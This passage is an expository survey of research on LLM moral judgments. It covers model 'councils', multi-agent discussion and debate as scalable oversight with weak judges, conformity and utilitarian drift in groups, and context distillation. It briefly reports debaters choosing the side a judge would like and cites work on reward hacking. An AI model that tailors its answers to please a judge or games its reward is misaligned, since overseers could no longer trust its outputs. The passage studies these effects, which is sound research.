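In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared the distributions of human and model opinion on 1,618 Reddit dilemmas, which had 51,776 human judgments in total. They asked models for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given, then took the absolute difference between the shares of human and model judgments that found the behavior acceptable. A "council" that drew its judgments from all the models had the smallest average difference, 0.22, compared with 0.25 for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models.

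Mixing models accounts for little of the council's success. An earlier version, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), lists OpenAI's o1 alone at 0.23. Both o1 and the council scored 0.29 when the temperature, which controls the randomness in sampling, was set to zero. Random sampling therefore brought the models closer to the human spread than adding other models to o1 did.

The gap widened where people disagreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, it was about 0.3 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. If people split evenly, a gap of 0.3 means the council split 80 to 20, which made an even dispute look fairly clear. Some of the gap may come from the setup, since people read the original posts while the models read versions that GPT-4o-mini rewrote to hide their source.

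The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 percent of the values in their explanations, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2 percent. The researchers then gave models information the panel didn't have, the values that people tend to raise on each topic, and this improved the match with human judgments by 64.3 percent.

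Reducing the council's votes to one label would discard whatever disagreement the council had preserved. A case that 32 voters decide by 17 to 15 gets the same label as one they decide by 31 to 1, so a student trained on the labels cannot learn which case was close. A developer could instead train on the vote shares, 53 and 97 percent in these cases, although some minority votes only reflect a careless reading of the case.

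Vote shares still leave out the reasons behind the votes. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority's label 88 to 89 percent of the time but differed from people in the moral grounds they gave. In the sister's case, a minority of the panel might point out that landlords often turn away people who have recovered from one bad year. The label "wrong" omits that point, which wouldn't make the lie right but is a good reason for her brother to attach his payslips.

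## How models discuss and debate, and whether it beats voting

In a vote, a good point in one model's reasoning can't change another model's answer. Suppose one of five models writes that the landlord will rely on the sister's form, and the other four don't mention him. If they could read the first model's reasoning, they might change their advice. Researchers use "debate" for two ways of letting models respond to each other's reasoning. In group discussion, the models revise their answers and then vote. In debate before a judge, two models argue against each other and a third party decides.

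### Two procedures

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed group discussion among copies of one model:

1. Each copy answers the question on its own.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning, then writes an updated answer.
3. The copies repeat the second step for a set number of rounds.
4. A majority vote settles any disagreement that remains.

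In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model correctly counted 595 gems and another counted 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. On arithmetic problems, one copy of ChatGPT was right 67.0 percent of the time. A vote of several copies was right 69.0 percent of the time, and three copies were right 81.8 percent of the time after two rounds of discussion. Sometimes every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote can't do.

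Debate before a judge comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who wanted a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone:

1. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. In training, one debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

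The original version lets both debaters give the same answer, but many later experiments assign them opposite sides.

The judge's task is easier because the debaters can narrow a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a very large number. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too, and her opponent points to it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

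Irving and colleagues tested this without language. A judge had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake one, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

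### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit of group discussion comes from the vote at the end. In their mathematical model, each copy of the language model has a weight for every answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After a copy reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds 1 to each answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer.

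Let W be a copy's total weight, p the share on the correct answer, and n the number of answers it reads. If the other copies have the same p, it expects to read n·p correct answers, so its expected new share is

(W·p + n·p) / (W + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Suppose telling the truth on the form is the right advice, and five identical copies each start with a weight of 3 on the truth and 2 on the lie. If four copies happen to recommend the truth, each copy's share of weight on the truth rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If only two do, it falls to 0.5. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the share stays at 0.6.

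Discussion can make the vote slightly less accurate. In this example, a vote of the five copies is right 68 percent of the time before discussion and 67 percent after one round. Accuracy drops because the copies have all read the same answers, which makes them more likely to be wrong on the same questions.

The proof requires each copy's belief to match the average belief of the copies it reads, which is true of identical copies that all read each other. More importantly, the model treats answers only as votes, so a copy gives a careful argument the same weight as a careless one. The model therefore leaves out the main reason to expect discussion to help.

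The experiments tested five copies of each of two small models on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, medicine, logic, common sense and other subjects. The table gives average accuracy when every copy read all the others' responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
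| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The averages make discussion look worse than it was on most subjects. With Qwen, voting got 99 percent of the arithmetic questions right, against 76 percent after two rounds of discussion. On the other six sets, the two methods were almost equal for Qwen, though voting still did better for Llama. When three copies of GPT-4 were tested on four of the sets, the two methods usually scored within a point of each other.

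Choi and colleagues also found that earlier work may have reported larger benefits from discussion because of how it extracted answers from the models' text. When they extracted Qwen's answers with the method of Du and colleagues, discussion scored 75.3 percent on grade-school math and voting scored 67.0 percent. When they told the copies to state their final answers in a fixed format, which is easier to extract correctly, voting scored 94.0 percent and discussion 88.7 percent.

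Average accuracy per copy barely changed between rounds on most subjects, as the martingale model predicts. But discussion seems to have made Qwen copies less accurate on arithmetic and formal logic. On arithmetic, they averaged 81 percent when answering alone and only 54 percent in the first recorded round of discussion. On formal logic, their accuracy fell from 49 to 40 percent over five rounds.

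### What has to be different for discussion to help

Let a be the probability that a copy with a wrong answer switches to the right one, and b the probability that a copy with the right answer switches to a wrong one. If a share p of the copies are right before a round, the round changes their expected accuracy by

(1 − p)·a − p·b

When copies move toward whatever answers they read, the two terms cancel. With p = 0.6, for example, a might be 0.3 and b 0.2. If correct arguments are more persuasive and raise a to 0.4, accuracy per copy rises by 4 percentage points. Whether the final vote beats one without discussion also depends on how much more often the copies now make the same mistakes.

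Several papers propose ways to create this asymmetry. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if copies take each other's stated confidence into account and confidence correlates with being right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains each model to criticize what it reads in a way that favors the truth. *When Debate Helps* (2026) emphasizes the final step, which has to recognize a correct minority answer by verifying it. All three approaches need some signal that correlates with the truth.

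Choi and colleagues showed how much such a signal helps by stopping copies from abandoning a correct answer once they had given it. Qwen's average rose to between 82 and 84 percent, but this requires an answer key. When they used the majority's answer instead, discussion improved to about 76 percent, still no better than the plain vote.

Logic puzzles are a favorable case for debate, because a model can check an argument against the rules. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Teams of models had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. The models first proposed full solutions, then discussed one character at a time and revised their answers, and finally voted on each role.

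After discussion, the share of puzzles that teams solved rose from 17 to 69 percent with four characters and from 3 to 36 percent with eight. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, but the teams' initial vote was unusually weak. It solved half as many four-character puzzles as the average model did alone (35 percent), perhaps because voting on each role separately can combine parts of incompatible solutions. The study also didn't test models that went through the characters again without seeing each other's arguments, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

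Wu and colleagues varied the size and makeup of the team, whether models saw each other's confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes and the difficulty of the puzzle. The models' initial accuracy mattered most, and 10 more points of it predicted about 6 more points of final accuracy. Mixing different strong models helped modestly, and early disagreement also predicted higher final accuracy. Showing models each other's confidence, changing the order and adding a second pass made no significant difference. Larger teams did better, but the researchers enlarged the team by adding the strongest model, so that model's ability may explain the gain.

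Models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash still reached the right answer in 34 percent of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30 percent, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6 percent. The stronger models could sometimes use the rules of the puzzle to reject the majority's wrong answer, and these reversals contributed the most to final accuracy. For the weakest model, discussion mostly spread the majority's existing answer.

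### Agreement after discussion

Discussion can also make it harder to tell which verdicts are doubtful. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether computer programs were correct. On 291 programs, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, but accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3 percent moved to the majority position the model had been shown.

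The models' arguments contributed little to the rise in unanimity. Asking each model to reconsider, without showing it any other verdict, produced about 80 percent of the rise. Showing the others' verdicts without their reasons produced 91.5 percent. Before discussion, disagreement among the models could have been used to spot two-thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. The 291 programs were easier than average, because Shu dropped any program on which a model gave an unreadable answer.

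A developer who uses discussion to produce training data should therefore record each model's vote before the discussion starts. A unanimous verdict afterward may only mean that the one model that took the landlord into account changed its vote to match the others.

### A weak judge and a strong critic

Debaters before a judge don't have to agree with each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. The stronger model, the proposer, wrote and defended a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of the stronger model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

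The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which weights identifying correct and incorrect answers equally. The table shows the improvement over consultancy. The last two columns give the share of the correct verdicts reviewed in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater / judge | Task | Improvement (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
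| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic wrote. The other two pairs met neither condition, so the study can't show which matters more. The explanation is also tentative because there were only five pairs. The first Qwen result depended partly on the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

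Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals made no significant difference, and the judge reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. Rebuttals may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that an extra round helped when training a model on mathematics with a weaker judge.

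*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an example where the first message was enough to change the judge's verdict. The problem was to build a tree, a kind of branching network, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number. The proposer's program accepted some impossible totals, but the judge at first approved it after trying only the test cases provided. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least 5, so the program should reject a total of 3. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

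In another case, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, but the program had no such rule. The judge then rejected the objection with high confidence.

### What carries over to value questions

The judge can also check some of the claims in a moral disagreement. If the proposer advises the sister to write "no", a critic can point out that the form asks about past tenancy problems and that her brother lost his last flat over unpaid rent. The judge can find both facts in her message and conclude that "no" would be false. A critic could also notice that the advice ignores the landlord or breaks a rule in the specification. If M0's bad advice mostly comes from oversights like these, one critique before the verdict might improve the training labels with little extra compute, though Elasky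 and colleagues didn't test tasks without checkable answers.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, even if they had strong prior beliefs. But those were factual claims, and the debaters could cite evidence.

Suppose the debaters in the sister's case agree on all the facts but disagree about whether her brother's chance of a home outweighs the landlord's claim to an honest answer. They can't reduce this question to a fact the judge can check, so the judge has to rely on its own sense of what matters or on which side argued more persuasively. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that one could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also worried that a debate follows one line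 of argument when many judgments require combining several. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, but the sister may have three reasons to be honest, and refuting the weakest doesn't show that she should lie.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 subjective questions from a pool made up mostly of moral dilemmas. Four models debated, and a weaker one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. Because these questions have no correct answers, the researchers measured persuasion instead of accuracy. Debaters won more often when they defended the position they had favored beforehand, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. But on a moral question, the position a model favors is its usual verdict, so this advantage could lead the judge to repeat the generator's bias.

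Other results give more reason to distrust the winner of a debate. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage. When models were given a description of the judge, they tended to choose the side that judge would probably like, even if they had favored the other one. And when GPT-5 compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against a model's own view as better, even though they were less persuasive in debate. Selecting training data by debate wins could therefore lead to different verdicts than selecting it by argument quality.

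Researchers can count how often models switch toward each verdict when discussing moral dilemmas as a group, but they can't tell from the counts alone which switches are corrections.

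## What group discussion does to moral verdicts

Suppose two copies of a model rate how acceptable it would be for the sister to write "no" on the landlord's form, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). One copy gives it a 2 and the other a 4. If they settle on 3 after discussing it, they have only averaged their ratings, but if they settle on 5, the discussion has led both to rate the lie as more acceptable. Experiments on moral dilemmas have found such shifts even when every member of the group is the same model.

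### Copies of one model

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compares how six models rated moral dilemmas alone and in groups. In the group condition, two or three copies of a model discussed a dilemma for six rounds. They were prompted to seek a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating from 1 to 7. In the main dilemmas, someone harms one person to help more people, so a higher rating is more utilitarian.

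Groups accepted harm more readily than single copies of the model did in personal dilemmas, but not in impersonal ones. In one example, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease, and the doctor has no legal way to stop the patient. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version and pressing a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life in the impersonal version.

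The researchers estimated the size of the shift with a statistical model that, leaving out its adjustments for individual dilemmas, has the form

ln[P(rating above k) / P(rating of k or below)] = β · G − κ_k

where G is 1 for a group and 0 for a single copy, and κ_k is a constant for each point k on the scale. Keshmirian and colleagues report that β was 0.64 for personal dilemmas (0.74 for pairs and 0.55 for groups of three) and −0.02 for impersonal ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. A β of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by e^0.64, or about 1.9. If a single copy rated an action above the midpoint 30 percent of the time, copies in a group would do so about 45 percent of the time.

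The table applies the same conversion to each model's estimate.

| Model | β, group compared with alone | A 30% chance of a rating above 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 43% |

GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three or more. When the models worked alone, it was the most opposed to personal harm, with an average rating of 2.66, and QwQ was the least opposed, at 3.56. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so a higher rating from a group may mean weaker disapproval rather than approval.

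Because the group members were copies of one model, a copy could mention a consideration that another had left out, but only one that the model could have come up with alone. When the researchers paired different models instead, the ratings moved away from accepting harm (β = −0.30). But pairs of models of different sizes shifted toward accepting harm even more strongly than the copies did (β = 1.40), so mixing models doesn't reliably prevent the effect.

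People also become more willing to accept such harm after discussing a dilemma in a group. Psychologists have studied why by varying whether an action has the best consequences and whether it breaks a moral norm. They use the answers to estimate how much someone cares about consequences and about norms, and how strongly the person prefers not to act. In human groups, only the concern for consequences seems to rise. The models changed in different ways. In groups, Gemma 3 became more utilitarian only when the action respected norms, Llama 3.3 favored the best overall outcome even when that meant breaking them, and Qwen3 and QwQ became more willing to endorse acting. The models' change in ratings resembles the human one, but that isn't good evidence that the same process produced it.

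One explanation for the human shift is that sharing responsibility makes a hard choice less stressful, since people in groups report less anxiety. It's hard to see how that would apply to copies of a model rating a hypothetical case.

### How one discussion moved from 2 to 6

An early version of the paper by Keshmirian and colleagues includes a full discussion between two copies of a model, which is more informative about the shift than the averages are. In the scenario, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The two copies rated the parent's decision to choose a child.

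The first copy gave it a 2, having already noted that the parent acts under duress and that choosing would save one child. The second copy agreed with this analysis, emphasized the duress more, and gave a 3. The ratings then rose to 4 and 5, and both copies finished the six rounds at 6. One went up to 7 in its private reflection afterward.

The first message therefore already contained the considerations that might justify a high rating, alongside its rating of 2. The main idea added after the opening round was that choosing a child shows "moral resilience", which sounds more like praise for the parent than a reason. Later messages mostly repeated earlier ones. One copy suggested a higher rating because the existing one might "underestimate the complexity of the situation", though complexity is no more a reason to raise a rating than to lower it. Neither copy argued for a lower rating.

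A rating of 6 may still be defensible, since many people would forgive a parent in that position. But the discussion doesn't show that reasoning moved the copies from 2 to 6. This is only one example, and other discussions may have contained better arguments.

### Blame verdicts and the order of speaking

Everyday conflicts are closer to the sister's question than wartime dilemmas are. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen took 1,000 Reddit posts on which human commenters had disagreed especially strongly about who was to blame. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss each post until the models agreed or had completed four rounds. They instructed the models to make finding the correct verdict their top priority and not to change their verdicts merely to reach a consensus.

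In one procedure, two models answered simultaneously in each round and then read each other's responses. The table shows the results as shares of all 1,000 posts.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Revised its first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

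GPT rarely changed its verdict. GPT and Gemini initially disagreed but later reached agreement on 290 posts. GPT changed its verdict on only six posts in total, so at least 284 of those agreements were on its original verdict. The same calculation for Claude and GPT gives at least 214 out of 245. Because the other model usually adopted GPT's verdict, and GPT initially blamed the narrator much less often than the others did, discussing a case with GPT probably made the verdicts more lenient.

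GPT may have been right in many of these cases, but the procedure gave its verdicts more weight only because they were hard to change.

In the other procedure, the models spoke in turn, so later speakers saw the earlier verdicts before giving their own. GPT was now one of the two models most influenced by others, along with Gemini, while Claude was less affected. Speaking order strongly affected GPT's and Gemini's verdicts.

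The researchers' statistical model suggests how GPT could be so stubborn in one procedure and so compliant in the other. It gives each possible verdict v a score, and a higher score makes the verdict more likely:

score(v) = θ + φ + α · [v was its own last verdict] + γ₁ · (times v appeared in earlier rounds) + γ₂ · (times v has appeared in this round)

Here θ is the model's general preference for that verdict and φ reflects the particular post. The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so α measures how strongly a model sticks to its own previous answer, while γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly it follows others. In the first round a model has no previous answer to stick to, so the other model's verdict can influence GPT if GPT answers second. When they answer simultaneously, GPT gives its first verdict without seeing the other model's, and a large α then keeps it at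 that verdict.

If this explanation is right, the order of speaking could decide the verdict in the sister's case. Suppose Gemini thinks she may write "no" and GPT thinks she shouldn't. If they answer simultaneously, Gemini will probably adopt GPT's view. If Gemini speaks first, GPT may agree to the lie, which would end the discussion with a unanimous verdict. A developer could detect this by running the discussion in both orders, then set aside any case where the verdict changes.

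Models that reached agreement also came to cite more of the same values. In discussions that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap in cited values rose by 30 to 60 percent, compared with 6 to 17 percent when the models never agreed. One model may have persuaded the other about what mattered, but the overlap could also have risen because a model that adopts a new verdict has to justify it and can easily reuse the values cited in the message it has just read.

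### Discussion and human preferences

A group's verdicts might still improve by some outside standard. *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, by Todorov, Müller and colleagues at the University of Groningen, tested this with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Five models (Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and a DeepSeek model) voted privately on 1,000 such dilemmas. If the vote wasn't unanimous, the models read each other's reasons and spoke in random order for up to five rounds.

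All five models agreed on 36.4 percent of the dilemmas at the start and 94.7 percent by the end. To compare the models with people, the researchers estimated how much each attribute, such as age, affects the probability of sparing someone. The absolute difference between the models' estimate and the human one, averaged over nine attributes, rose from 0.209 for the initial votes to 0.315 for the group decisions.

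| Attribute | Initial votes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| Obeying traffic law | 0.758 | 0.995 |
| Number of lives | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| Social status | 0.010 | 0.169 |
| Passengers or pedestrians | 0.475 | 0.578 |
| Fitness | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| Swerving or staying on course | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Gender | 0.112 | 0.005 |

Todorov and colleagues attribute the increase to discussion turning moderate preferences into absolute rules, such as always saving humans over animals. They found that models in the minority very readily switched to the majority's view.

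Some of this change probably doesn't come from discussion. The initial figure pools five separate votes per dilemma, while the final one uses a single group decision. Reducing five votes to one by itself makes preferences look more extreme. If five models each independently spared the humans 80 percent of the time, a simple majority would spare them 94 percent of the time without any discussion. The difference between the chances of sparing humans and sparing animals would rise from 0.60 to 0.88, which is a large part of the change the study found for this attribute.

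The results for individual models avoid this problem because they compare each model's own votes before and after discussion. Qwen moved 0.209 farther from human preferences, Grok 0.038 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.005, while Llama moved 0.065 closer and DeepSeek 0.007. The average change is 0.036 farther away, about a third of the headline increase, and without Qwen the other four moved slightly closer on average. So the study is good evidence that these groups lost the moderation of the pooled votes, but weaker evidence that discussion worsened each model's judgments. A majority vote on the initial answers would be the right comparison.

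Distance from human preferences is also a questionable measure of moral quality. If the Moral Machine's participants favored a doctor over a homeless person, a group that refused to consider social status would score worse for it. Being too absolute is a more convincing fault when thoughtful people are torn, because a developer can't use near-unanimous verdicts to teach a model to convey that uncertainty.

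### Better reasoning, conformity or the procedure

The groups of copies may have shifted because they reasoned better. One copy can notice something another missed. A utilitarian would say six rounds of discussion helped the model overcome an unreasoned aversion to hands-on harm.

Follow-up experiments by Keshmirian and colleagues make this explanation less likely. They told some copies to reason from moral duties and others from consequences. Pairs that reasoned only from duties still became more accepting of harm, but mixed pairs became less accepting of it. The mixed pairs' discussions may have included better arguments for respecting duties. If so, the ordinary groups shifted because their discussions were one-sided, not because they reasoned better.

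Evidence from people also gives little support to the idea that reflection leads people to favor sacrifice. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences.

Conformity explains why groups agree, but it can't easily explain why copies move in one direction. Suppose two copies have ratings x₁ and x₂, and each moves a fraction c of the way toward the other. Their new ratings add up to

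x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁) + x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂

so their average hasn't changed. Nor does it help if the copy that speaks first has more influence, because both copies start with the same rating on average. For conformity to produce the shift, copies would have to give more ground to a higher rating than to a lower one, and that tendency would itself need explaining. Conformity is a much better explanation when the models differ. If Gemini starts out harsher than GPT and does nearly all of the conforming, the average moves toward GPT.

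A third possibility is that the procedure brings out a bias that a single answer wouldn't reveal. The group prompt instructions were to contribute a detailed response and work toward consensus, and models trained to be agreeable may respond by praising the last message and going a little further in the same direction. In the discussion about the parent, nearly every message opened by appreciating the other copy's thoughtfulness. Keshmirian and colleagues used an automated classifier, which labeled approval as the main emotion in 33 percent of group arguments and 12 percent of arguments by single copies. This could be approval of the harmful act or of the other speaker.

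A simple test would be to ask other groups how acceptable it is to refuse to poison the patient, rather than how acceptable it is to poison the patient. If discussion makes models more utilitarian, the ratings for refusing should fall. If those ratings rise too, the groups have become more approving of whatever they discuss.

To separate the effect of the other speakers from that of extra thinking, a study needs more conditions, like those Shu used for verdicts on computer programs. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used similar conditions for factual questions in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered independently. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate conditions: after reflecting alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasons.

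Copies changed 37 percent of their answers when they reflected alone. When a copy had kept its answer after reflecting, it switched to another copy's answer 29 percent of the time after seeing what the others had chosen. The wording of the request also affected how often answers changed. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 percent when told to reconsider. Seeing the others' reasons made individual copies more accurate, but a majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35 percent of the time whether the copies had read each other's reasons or only reflected alone.

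The same design would work for moral ratings. If the average rises when copies reflect alone, the discussion partner isn't needed to explain the shift. If it rises only when they see the others' ratings, the copies are following those ratings. If it rises only when they also see the reasons, the researchers could show those reasons to a fresh copy, without the ratings or the instruction to seek consensus. If the fresh copy's ratings shifted by the same amount, that would be good evidence that the arguments caused the shift, though it wouldn't show that the arguments are good.

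The shift among copies seems most likely to come from a bias that the procedure brings out, while conformity seems to explain most of what happened when GPT discussed blame with other models. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would rule out better reasoning as an explanation.

### What a student would inherit

A student model trained on verdicts from a discussion learns them regardless of what caused them. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) describes a method where several models debate, and one model then trains on the consensus answer and the reasoning, with the parts specific to the debate removed. Removing those parts makes sense for problems with checkable answers, but with moral verdicts it would remove the evidence of how the group reached its verdict. For example, the training data would show a rating of 6 with a tidy justification, but not that the first copy of the model had given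 a 2.

The student would then give the group's rating when it answers alone. A developer who had tested only single copies of M0 would have underestimated the student's willingness to accept personal harm. The student also replaces the earlier model in the next round of debate. If discussion pushes ratings in the same direction again, each round could add to the shift, though nobody has measured this for moral verdicts.

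What the student learns would also depend on which models took part and how the discussion was organized. Training Gemini on its simultaneous discussions with GPT would largely mean training it on GPT's views of blame, which a developer could get more easily by asking GPT directly. With a fixed speaking order, the student would learn the habits of whichever model tended to go first. A student trained on the Groningen groups' decisions would learn to save humans over animals nearly every time, but not that two of the five models may have disagreed at first.

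## Context distillation: training a model to act as if prompted

Context distillation is the simplest case to study because the only extra computation is reading added text. A model answers questions with a prompt, such as a page of principles about honesty and third parties, and the developer trains a copy to give the same answers without it. What the copy learns depends partly on how the training compares it with the original model. If this works, users get the advice the principles would have produced, without the model having to process those principles each time. Deliberative alignment does this with a safety policy, and Anthropic has removed system prompts from training data in the same way.

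### The objective

From here on, c stands for the added prompt, x for the user's question and y for an answer. The teacher and the student each assign a probability to every possible answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y) / Q(y)], summed over all answers y

KL(P ‖ Q) is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is under P than under Q. It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. An answer that is common under P but very rare under Q adds a lot to the average, while one that is common under Q but very rare under P adds little directly, because it is seldom drawn. KL(P ‖ Q) therefore usually differs from KL(Q ‖ P).

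Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation with the teacher's probabilities first, which is called forward KL. In the notation used here, the student minimizes

L = KL(M0(y | c, x) ‖ M1(y | x)) = Σ M0(y | c, x) · ln M0(y | c, x) − Σ M0(y | c, x) · ln M1(y | x)

The student can't change the first sum, so it can lower L only by making the teacher's answers more probable. Fine-tuning the student on answers sampled from the prompted teacher approximates minimizing L.

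In the 2021 experiments, the teacher's prompt was a set of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The researchers put this prompt ahead of existing text, half of it from Stack Exchange, instead of having the teacher write answers. At each position in the text, they recorded the teacher's probabilities for the 50 most likely next tokens. The student learned to match those probabilities without the prompt.

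Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would not have taught the model to act as if prompted. With the numbers 1 to 63 in its context, a model predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning on that list teaches it to predict lists that start at 1. Similarly, fine-tuning on a page of principles might teach a model to write such pages rather than to follow them.

The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of the tests, though contractors preferred the prompted one about 53 percent of the time. Anthropic used the same method for the assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

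In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) trained a student model on answers written by a teacher, and could delete the teacher's working first. In one test the teacher saw a task description with four examples, while the student saw only the input. Training raised the student's score for overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, so the student gained about three-quarters of the prompt's benefit. Much of the improvement probably came from learning what the task was, since the student could not have known this before training.

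Another of their experiments shows how a student can learn the wrong cue. A number in the prompt specified which of four tasks to perform. When each number always came with the same kind of text in training, the student relied heavily on the text. It scored 68 percent with the right number and 61 percent with a wrong one. Mixing the texts across the numbers cut the score with a wrong number to 16 percent. Similarly, a student that learned about honesty only from questions about rental forms might not apply it anywhere else.

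### Letting the student write the answers

A student trained on the teacher's text never practices continuing its own. If it opens its reply to the sister with a sentence the teacher wouldn't have written, its training included no example of how to recover. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this by having the student write during training:

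1. The student answers the question without the prompt.
2. The teacher, which has the prompt, reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens the teacher considers likelier than the student does, and lowers the probability of tokens it considers less likely.

The loss is the average over positions t of

KL(M1(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ M0(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

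where y₁…yₜ₋₁ is what the student has written so far. The student's probabilities now come first, which makes this reverse KL.

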